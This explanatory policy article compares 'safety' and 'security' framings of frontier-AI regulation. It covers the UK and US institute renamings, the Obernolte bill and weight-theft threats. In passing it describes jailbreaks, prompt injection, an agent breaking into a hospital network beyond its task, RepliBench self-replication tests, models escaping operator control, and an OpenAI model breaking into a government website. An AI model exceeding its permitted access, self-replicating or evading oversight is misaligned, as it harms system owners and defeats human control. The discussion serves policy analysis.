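# AI safety or AI security: how the choice of framing shapes the regulation of frontier models

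## What safety and security mean, and which risks are in dispute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Regulators use two terms, "safety" and "security", to describe the dangers of these models. Governments used "safety" at the first summit on the subject, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. Officials and legislators have since written rules for frontier models under the heading of safety, security, or both.

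Safety and security both mean protection from harm, and many people use the words interchangeably, but they come from separate professions with different habits. A legislator worried about faulty products will probably ask for tests before sale, while one worried about spies will probably ask for locks, vetting and secrecy. It is less clear whether actual rules for frontier models follow this pattern, because several of the risks have elements of both product faults and spying.

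### The distinction in engineering

In engineering, safety is protection against unintended failures, and security is protection against people who try to cause failures. Aviation authorities run the two as separate systems. Safety officials set standards for aircraft facilities and check that crews follow procedure, while security officials screen passengers and cargo, reinforce cockpit doors and put air police on flights. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) recounts that diplomats also dealt with nuclear accidents and nuclear sabotage separately in negotiations and treaties. The paper's example from medicine shows that a manufacturer with a working safety process had not necessarily considered attackers. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage risk, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance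 telling them to consider cybersecurity as well, and Congress legislated on the point in 2022.

Security needs different tools from safety because an opponent reacts to defences. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If only noise can damage the message, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes to see whether anything changed. If Eve can intercept the message, a checksum does not protect it, because she can alter the text and compute a new checksum to match. Alice then needs a message authentication code, which also detects changes but requires a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

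Qi and colleagues describe the contrast between safety and security in machine-learning terms. Let θ be the model's parameters, x a situation the model meets, and L(θ, x) the harm done. Safety work usually minimises an expected loss, so the engineer looks for the θ that makes the average of L(θ, x) as small as possible over the situations the model will normally meet. Security work is a minimax problem. An attacker picks the worst situation within reach, so the defender has to make the maximum of L(θ, x) as small as possible.

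A rare fault can matter little for safety but a great deal for security. Suppose a fault occurs by chance once in a million uses. A service with ten million uses a day would have about ten incidents daily, which its operator may well tolerate, but an attacker who has found the fault can trigger it every time. Security researchers therefore tend to reject a defence after a single successful attack, while safety researchers count a lower failure rate as progress. Improving one can even worsen the other. For example, training a model on hostile inputs makes it harder to fool but often less accurate on ordinary inputs.

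### Two ways to apply it to AI

Qi and colleagues sort AI risks chiefly by what needs protection. Safety means preventing the AI system from harming the outside world, and security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. They count a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as a safety failure, along with a rogue AI escaping control. Security failures include tampering with training data and extracting private records from a finished model. They also distinguish accidents from the acts of adversaries, but concede that the distinction is sometimes unclear, since some people feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun.

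Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent alone. They formally define safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. Security is its property of staying resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, preserving their confidentiality, integrity and availability. They compare safety to a building's sound structure and sprinklers, and security to its locks and badges. In their view, regulating for safety means testing before deployment and robustness requirements, while regulating for security means cybersecurity standards and incident response.

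The two schemes classify many risks the same way. Under both, stealing a copy of a model is a security problem, and an AI system drifting out of its operators' control is a safety problem. They differ when a person uses a working model to hurt someone else. For example, a fraudster might ask a chatbot for a thousand convincing letters and get them because the developer built in no safeguard against the request. This is a safety failure under the first scheme, because nobody has attacked the AI system and the harm falls on outsiders, but a security matter under the second, because of the fraudster's intent.

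The second scheme doesn't clearly fit his case either. Lin and colleagues formally define security as covering attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and he attacked none of these. Their chatbot examples raise the same problem. They list avoiding inherently harmful instructions under safety, and preventing deliberate misuse to write malicious code under security, so the same chatbot answer could belong in either category, depending on who asked for it and why.

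### Four risks, and the one that nobody can place

Most of the argument over frontier models concerns four risks. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Model theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used.

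Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines the term more narrowly. Its glossary reserves it for systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". According to the report, this can happen only if a system has the necessary capabilities, has a propensity to use them against its operators, and is deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The report allows that a malicious person could deliberately create that propensity by designing or instructing a system to escape oversight.

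The same glossary defines the fourth risk, a cyberattack, as a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, for example to steal or destroy information. It overlaps with the other three. Using a model to attack a hospital is also misuse, and a spy who breaks into a developer's network to take the weights is also committing theft. An AI agent, a system that uses tools and takes actions with little or no human oversight, may also break into something while pursuing a goal of its own. If no person meant any harm, that intrusion is strictly speaking not a cyberattack, because the definition requires malice, though the effect on the computer's owner may be much the same.

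Both academic schemes class theft as a security risk. Loss of control is usually classed as a safety risk, but some sources treat it as a security risk too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda from the think tank RAND, the security company Irregular and others, includes among its priorities the study of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on. In February 2025, the UK government told Parliament in a written statement that the renamed institute's concerns included risks from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Others worried that the word "security" would draw attention away from such risks. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, published by the Center for AI Policy the same month, compares attending only to misuse with worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the condition of the aircraft.

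Definitions conflict on whether misuse is a matter of safety or security. Bengio and colleagues define the safety of an AI system as its being unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and keep "security" for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. The British government treats misuse as a security matter. Its press release on the renaming, quoted in the newsletter Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as AI risks "with security implications". Yet the British institute, which has "security" in its name because of misuse, also supplies the secretariat for the international report, where misuse comes under safety.

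Cisco (2025), which makes network equipment, defines AI safety as ethical, reliable, fair and transparent behaviour in line with human values, and AI security as the protection of AI systems from threats. Under these definitions, a terrorist's use of a compliant chatbot would be a safety matter, if it fits either category. The experts quoted in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) disagreed particularly about what safety means. Some said it means that a system functions reliably, for example that a self-driving car stops at red lights. Others included deepfakes, bias and jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Lin and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a standard security problem.

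Misuse is called both a safety problem and a security problem because it involves a person with bad intentions, whom security specialists are trained to look for, and a system that harms outsiders, which safety specialists look for. Qi and colleagues accept both labels. Developers do safety work when they train a model to refuse harmful requests, and security work when they defend those refusals against determined users who try to get around them.

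They apply the same reasoning to a dispute about whether jailbreaks matter. Critics had pointed out that the bomb-making instructions people extracted from chatbots were naive and impractical. This is a fair point about safety, since little harm would follow, but it does not show that the chatbots were secure. The safeguard failed, and the same failure in a more capable model could be serious.

### Three senses of "AI security"

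"Security" is also ambiguous, and for readers of statutes its ambiguity may be the worse of the two. In February 2025 Axios reported that experts universally agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, such as hacks and data breaches, but that same month the British government was using the word to refer to weapons and crime. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues wrote that the term may refer to either the protection of AI systems from cyber threats or the national-security implications of advanced AI. They recommended that researchers search existing AI laws and bills for ambiguous terms.

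The meaning of "security" depends on what the speaker wants to protect. It may be the AI system, as when a bank wants its chatbot to ignore instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a document. It may be the developer's secrets, above all the weights but also training methods and research results, which need protection from insiders, rivals and foreign intelligence services. Or it may be the country, meaning its hospitals, power grid and population, which could face an attack that AI made possible or easier, and the attacker may be a customer of the developer in good standing.

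A developer can do well on one of these standards and badly on another. Strong protection against theft of the weights does not protect the country if the company sells anyone access to the model's capabilities. A company that publishes its weights for anyone to download doesn't have to worry about theft, but the country is arguably less secure because the company can no longer cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous.

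When the thief is a foreign state, protecting a developer's secrets also starts to serve the national interest. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, who ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft or sabotage of AI assets first in importance. On this view, a company's trade secret becomes a national asset. That matters politically because officials can more easily justify exceptional measures once they have presented an issue as a threat to the nation. Scholars call presenting an issue this way securitisation.

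The ranking warrants some caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing. They disclose that several of the recommendations match Irregular's services, and RAND had the paper independently peer-reviewed for that reason.

They also use "security" broadly, writing that AI security standards protect AI systems from "both unintentional failures and intentional adversarial attacks". This definition includes accidents, which engineers have traditionally treated as a safety matter. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues include misuse under safety, although the British government classes it as a security issue.

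### One attack by three routes

Suppose an intrusion shuts down the computers of a regional hospital network for a week, and a frontier model did the skilled part of the work by finding an unknown flaw, writing the code to exploit it and moving from machine to machine. This could have happened in at least three ways, all with the same effect on patients. A thief may have copied the model's weights and run it on rented servers. A paying customer may have used prompts to get past its safeguards. Or an agent working on an unrelated job may have broken in without being told to, because the hospital's machines held something useful for its task.

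| Who carries out the attack | By intent (Lin and colleagues) | By what needs protection (Qi and colleagues) | Broad "safety" (Bengio and colleagues) | "Security" of the country | Most direct precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with stolen weights | Security | Security at the developer, then safety at the hospital | Security for the theft, safety for the misuse | Security | Guard the weights |
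| Customer who defeats the safeguards | Security | Security for the safeguard, safety for the hospital | Safety (malicious use) | Security | Harden the safeguards and watch accounts |
| Agent that nobody instructed | Safety | Safety | Safety (malfunction) | Security | Limit and test what the agent can do |

The developer's work on refusals gives little protection once someone has stolen the weights, because the thief can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot monitor servers it does not know about. The useful precautions are those that prevent theft, such as strict access controls, staff vetting, and hardware that shields the weights even while the model is running. Gekker and colleagues rank two such hardware measures among their top ten priorities. Someone who thinks in terms of security would quickly arrive at these precautions, but someone who thinks of safety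 as good behaviour by the model might never consider them.

The customer never had access to the weights, so securing them better would not have prevented the harm. The developer needs testers who attack the safeguards as hard as a criminal would, which Qi and colleagues observe was rare in early testing of language models. How the event is classified may also determine who is liable. In the United States, they write, a company that installed no safeguards could be liable for downstream harm. If the company followed best practice and a user still got past the safeguards, a court might find that the user's actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. A developer facing a legal claim from the hospital would therefore have good reason to call the event an attack.

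Developers can address the risk from the agent only by training the model towards the intended goals, testing how it behaves under pressure, and restricting what it can reach, because there is no intruder to keep out or criminal to catch. Bengio and colleagues single out three features of the setting: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI can access, and which actions it is permitted to take. These look like safety measures, but security specialists also arrive at them by their own reasoning. In their agenda, Gekker and colleagues rank permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance because an agent can itself become the threat, so they would in effect manage it like an unvetted employee.

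For an official concerned with protecting the country, the three versions hardly differ, because the urgent problem in each is that a model can do this to a hospital. A test of cyber capability before release would detect that ability, which all three versions depend on. It would provide no evidence about whether the weights are well guarded, and little about whether the safeguards hold or the agent stays within its task.

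### Languages with one word

English speakers can argue over whether to say "safety" or "security" because English has a word for each idea. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan*, as do Russian (*bezopasnost*), German (*Sicherheit*), Spanish (*seguridad*) and Italian (*sicurezza*). Speakers of these languages can still draw the distinction, but they have to add a qualifier. German engineers, for instance, sometimes write *Betriebssicherheit* for safety in operation and *Angriffssicherheit* for security against attack.

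The ordinary Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translator who uses it will give "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" the same name, hiding the British renaming. When a Chinese official says *anquan*, English readers see whichever word the translator chose. An apparent shift towards or away from national security may therefore reflect the translator's choice rather than the official's meaning.

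Qi and colleagues cite a precedent from nuclear diplomacy, where American officials found it easier to share safety technology with other countries than security technology, because explaining how a nuclear site is guarded can expose its weaknesses. The officials therefore had to make very clear which they were offering, particularly to people whose language has one word for both. With AI, the misunderstanding could also arise in English. If the United States proposed an agreement on "AI safety" and meant it to include security, negotiators from elsewhere, used to seeing the two separated in other fields, might be surprised by its scope. A text that names specific events, such as the copying of weights or the release of a model with a given capability, is easier to translate without misunderstanding than one that names the category.

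### Five questions to ask of a rule

Because the labels are this loose, it is more reliable to compare rules by what they do. The same five questions can be asked of a statute, an executive order or a voluntary code.

Possible triggers for a rule include the computing power used to train a model, a score on a test of dangerous capability, a planned release, an export, or an incident that has already happened. In the hospital example, a trigger based on cyber capability would apply to the model in all three versions, while a trigger based on theft would apply only in the first.

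A rule may regulate the model, the weights, the developer's procedures or the customer's access. As the example showed, a duty to guard weights does not cover the customer or the agent.

Who enforces the rule, and does anyone outside the developer enforce it at all? A standards institute, a trade ministry, an intelligence agency and a state attorney general have different expertise and very different powers.

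Security specialists have good reason to withhold details, since an account of a weakness can help the next attacker. According to Lin and colleagues, openness about how a model works helps people find faults and trust the model, but may also reveal its vulnerabilities. When regulators withhold test results, outsiders cannot check whether the tests were any good.

The fifth question is what happens after a breach. The sanction may be a fine, a ban on release or a criminal charge. If the only consequence is embarrassment, the other four answers matter less than they appear to.

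If framing shapes regulation, the five answers should differ between rules labelled "safety" and rules labelled "security". Security rules would probably rely more on secrecy and on agencies with national-security powers, and safety rules more on published tests and product-style duties. Where the answers are the same for both, the choice of word has changed little beyond the title.

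## Britain and the United States rename their AI safety institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Biden administration created an American counterpart. Both institutes test frontier models by agreement with the developers and publish some of the results, but they are not regulators and cannot fine a company or stop a release. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name. Because the institutes had no enforcement powers, the new names could affect only which risks the staff examined and what they told the public.

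### Kyle's announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. His department explained it the same day in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote about the change to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, and he also made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

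All three documents give the same examples of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In all three, Kyle's department also promised to work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and to set up a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry). The documents differ on the institute's other work.

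| | Press release, 14 February | Letter to the committee, 24 February | Written statement, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and freedom of speech | The institute "will not focus" on them | The institute "will not focus" on them; other programmes in the department deal with them | The team's work "doesn't centre on" them; other programmes in the department deal with them |
| Loss of control | No mention | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | The same passage, with a promise that the institute will be "critical" to the response |
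| Whether the work changes | It "won't change" | The new name "better reflects" the focus and fits public expectations | The priorities are the ones the team has "always focussed on" |

The assurance that nothing would change is hard to reconcile with the decision to drop bias. When Rishi Sunak founded the institute as prime minister, he said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025). Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, found that the institute had invited grant applications on such subjects, including the danger that AI would reinforce biases in transport or emergency services.

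Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had a better case when he said that it had focused on security from the start, since its most prominent tests had. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and the joint reports dealt mainly with biological, cyber and software-development capabilities. Kyle was probably describing this work when he told Parliament that the institute's priorities were unchanged. The institute addressed social harms through its grants, which were a smaller and less visible part of its work.

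The government said more about loss of control within ten days of the press release. After the release, Meyer concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok", and he asked Hogarth why. Kyle's letter and statement then cited a warning from the first International AI Safety Report that models might be dangerous without any malicious person directing them. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks and that Britain could not ignore them. The documents don't show whether he was answering critics or had always meant to say this. He assigned no team to these risks, although he had created one for criminal misuse.

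Kyle gave Onwurah two reasons for the change. Over the previous 18 months, he wrote, AI systems had clearly become better at the things that matter most to national security. He also thought the public expected an organisation like the institute to concentrate on serious risks, though he cited no survey. He wrote in the same letter that the institute was to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether "open or closed", meaning whether or not the developer publishes the weights. In the written statement, he praised American companies for taking security seriously but said Britain still needed to scrutinise models from everywhere.

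### Objections to the British renaming

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, told the Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. The objection was awkward for the government, whose press release had presented the institute as a way to raise public confidence in AI and so speed its adoption.

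Andrew Dudfield, of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, called the decision a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was particularly concerned about the data that companies use to train models. He argued that if the government did not examine the choice of data, the largest internet platforms would make that choice for everyone, out of public view.

In her statement, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed the signs that the renamed institute might investigate the use of frontier models in defence and intelligence. She wrote that these models have cyber vulnerabilities and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from them. But she feared that officials would carry out superficial checks "under the banner of security" and then clear the models for military use before they were ready.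 She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry, of the kind that engineers apply to safety-critical systems.

The government replied to Birtwistle in Kyle's letter to the committee. Kyle wrote that his department handled bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies for discrimination, and its AI assurance programme, which aims to ensure that the economy adopts AI responsibly. This answered the charge that the government had abandoned the subject, but neither programme, as Kyle described it, involved testing frontier models before release.

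Khlaaf's objection was harder to address. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, to explore using AI in public services. A different part of the department, the Sovereign AI unit, negotiated the agreement, but it was the sort of partnership she wanted to keep separate from evaluation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Unless Parliament grants that power, an institute completely separate from the companies might have little to test.

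Meyer read the renaming as part of a British effort to align with President Trump. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The British government said it declined because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. The timing suggests American influence, but Kyle's three documents contain no direct evidence of it. The promise to stay away from "freedom of speech" is perhaps the best clue. None of the British critics had accused the institute of threatening free speech, but the American vice-president had just made censorship one of his main complaints about technology regulation.

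### From Vance's speech to CAISI

In his speech at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, which had been the title of an earlier conference (Vance, *Remarks*, 2025). His four main points were that American AI should remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the technology should create jobs for American workers. He also said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

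Vance treated security differently. According to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, gather foreign data and spread propaganda. He promised that the administration would block such efforts and safeguard American AI. Security here meant protecting the country and its companies' technology, and Vance thought it justified firm government action. He associated safety with European rules on online content. He said that protecting a child from an online predator was different from preventing an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation.

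Four months later, Howard Lutnick, the U.S. commerce secretary, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 3 June 2025). Unlike Kyle, he didn't put "security" in the name. He complained that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. Yet he kept national security as the centre's purpose, saying that CAISI would ensure that commercial AI remained secure to "our national security standards".

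In its task list, the department made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would help write voluntary standards, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and follow the international competition in AI. It would also search adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden means of access) and "other covert, malicious behavior".

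Bias and loss of control do not appear on the list. The emphasis on demonstrable risks left little room for loss of control, since the evidence for it in mid-2025 still came largely from forecasts and laboratory tests. The item on covert behaviour came close, but it applied only to foreign systems, although an American model could also behave in ways its developer had not intended. The list also gave CAISI a task unrelated to testing, which was to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That task gives CAISI some reason not to publish findings that foreign regulators could use.

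Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, called it a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber and biological capability carried on from the old institute, which fits MacKenzie's account, while the work against foreign regulation fits Carvao's.

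### The bill to put "security" in the name

The executive branch had created CAISI and could rename, shrink or close it. To give it a basis in law, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors. The bill would replace "Standards" with "Security" in the American centre's name, making it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keeping the initials. The change was so recent that a clause amending the table of contents in the 16 June draft still used "Standards".

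The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, justified it in terms of security and competition. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he said the bill would support better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure and maintain American leadership in AI.

The U.S. House of Representatives draft does not contain the word "safety". The director's first duty is to evaluate and improve security measures for AI systems and reduce the risk of misuse. The sponsors listed seven threats, all concerning attacks on AI systems, their data or their safeguards. These include tampering with a model, jailbreaks, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A separate duty covers voluntary tests for cyber capability and for chemical, biological,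 radiological and nuclear threats. These tests could be classified, whereas Lutnick's list had mentioned only unclassified ones.

The draft still leaves room for much of what engineers call safety. It includes standards for the reliability and robustness of AI systems and for interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The director could also evaluate any flaw that results from an AI system, or any other system he or she considered relevant. The draft would therefore allow CAISI to study loss of control but not require it to.

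The sponsors restricted the centre's influence on regulation more strictly than the subjects it could study. They gave the director no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. Developers would take part voluntarily, and the director could choose whether to publish an evaluation. Information that a company supplied would remain confidential unless the company agreed to disclosure, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. Existing reporting duties would stay in force, so a state could presumably still act on information it had demanded under its own law. It is less clear whether the ban would cover test results that CAISI itself produced with a company's help. This matters because the most useful results will often depend on access that the company provided.

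Members argued mainly about money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress had given the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Babin also wanted more than $20 million. Obernolte also tried to remove the draft's cap of 15 specially recruited technical experts, but withdrew that amendment too.

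In November, Obernolte told reporters that House Republicans hoped to get an AI bill from the summer passed before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). As the newspaper described it, the bill would also establish CAISI by statute and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Republicans had reason to hurry because Democrats had won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, including at least 259 seats in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

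### What the institutes did under their new names

The British institute continued to work on loss of control. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, its researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills that an AI system would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power and its own weights. The models they tested could do many of the component tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million in initial funding for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Meyer's fear that the institute had given up on the subject was reasonable on the day of the press release but turned out to be wrong.

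The AI Security Institute kept some of its work on social harms. In October 2026 its website still described the government's aim as advanced AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and featured a large study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people. Meyer had listed the manipulation of public opinion among the societal subjects of the institute's earlier work. Persuasion can be treated as a security matter because a hostile state might use it, whereas an unfair decision about a welfare claim involves no adversary. This may explain why the institute kept studying persuasion after the change but stopped studying unfair decisions.

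The institute also acted on Kyle's instruction to test models from any country. It compared cyber skills and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models, and with recruiting leading technical staff into government at lower salaries than companies pay. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. Ministers cited cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats". By then models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing and training, and an OpenAI model had broken into an Australian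 government website. A minister can fund research on such incidents from a security budget without deciding whether they count as cyberattacks or loss of control.

CAISI's early work closely followed Lutnick's new task list, which covered both technical security testing and assessments of foreign political influence. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. The evaluators also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives.

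In April 2026 a new director of the centre lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the parent standards agency took over as acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) found that the centre had also stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. The centre's budget of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British institute's.

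The administration renamed the centre again in the autumn, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred term for AI. At about the same time, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought the president's attention could bring the centre more prominence and money. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was competing with the intelligence agencies over who should test frontier models.

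The renaming of CAISI in June 2025 does not explain why it stopped publishing in 2026, since it published the DeepSeek comparison under its new name and stopped during a year of upheaval in its leadership. The British institute, with "security" in its title, kept publishing research about both attackers and badly behaved models. Money, steady staffing and a government willing to let the institute publish seem to have mattered more than either institute's name. The written remits explain the work better than the names do. Britain dropped bias and added models from every country, the United States added the comparison with adversaries, and most of the visible changes followed from those decisions.

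### The international network changes its name too

The two institutes also belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members had openly used the language of safety. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement (2024), the members promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

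In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. This explains why they added "measurement" but not why they removed "safety". The most likely reason is that the United States, a member, had already stopped using the word, though the British announcement does not confirm this.

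The members also avoided "security", which was probably sensible because governments that disagree about which dangers matter can still agree on how to run a sound test. At a later meeting in Seoul, they worked on testing methods and produced a shared document on good practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

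### How a testing body shapes rules

The Associated Press draws a comparison with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and then prescribe standards for manufacturers. The AI institutes can do the testing, but somebody else has to write the rules, so the institutes have influence by supplying what the rule-makers need.

To regulate only the most dangerous models, legislators have to define them, and a definition based on capability requires a test. The institute's remit determines which tests exist. Under Obernolte's bill, the director would have 180 days to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system" based on its capabilities. The bill attaches no obligations to the definition, but legislators could reuse it in a later statute. If the centre had spent its budget on cyber and biological tests, the definition would probably reflect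 those risks, and a model prone to escaping control might fall outside it.

A separate draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would give CAISI a more direct role by having it certify the private auditors who check whether developers follow their own risk frameworks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI would still not be a regulator, but what it expects a competent auditor to look for could determine what companies have to prove.

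Test results also affect which rules seem worthwhile. For example, if open models reach the cyber skills of closed ones within four to seven months, as the British institute's tests suggest, a rule that restricts access to a closed model may give hospitals and banks only about that long to repair their systems. A minister could use the figure to argue for spending the time on repairs, or for regulating open models as well. Campaigners against bias have no comparable figure from the institute, because measuring bias in frontier models is no longer its job.

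The institutes' influence depends on access and publication, and neither institute can guarantee both. Congress can learn only from the CAISI evaluations it sees. In Britain, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A law making its tests compulsory would end its dependence on companies' goodwill, but companies might then share less than they do now because the institute's findings could keep a model off the market.

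## Rules against the theft of model weights

Theft of model weights is a frontier developer's clearest security problem, because it involves an adversary, something worth stealing and a place to guard. Academics who classify AI risks differently agree that it belongs under security. If a security framing leads to a distinctive kind of rule, that should be easiest to see in the rules against weight theft.

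### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights avoids the large cost of training it. RAND (2024), a report on protecting weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), so someone who already had GPT-4's weights could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of training it.

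A thief who has a model's weights needs only computers and its architecture (its structure before training) to run the model outside the developer's supervision and safeguards. The architecture can sometimes be inferred from the weights.

Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage, so a thief needs time to move them and the developer has a chance to notice. Most employees who work with the model never need to read the weights directly. Still, when RAND published its report, it knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently, citing leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

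### Attack routes and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways an attacker could obtain model weights. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software, tricking an employee out of a password, or finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. Others are espionage methods, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee, getting an agent hired, or tampering with equipment before the supplier delivers it. The most extreme physical attacks on the list are armed break-in and military takeover. Because many of these methods can work independently, a developer can't make up for careless hiring by buying better software.

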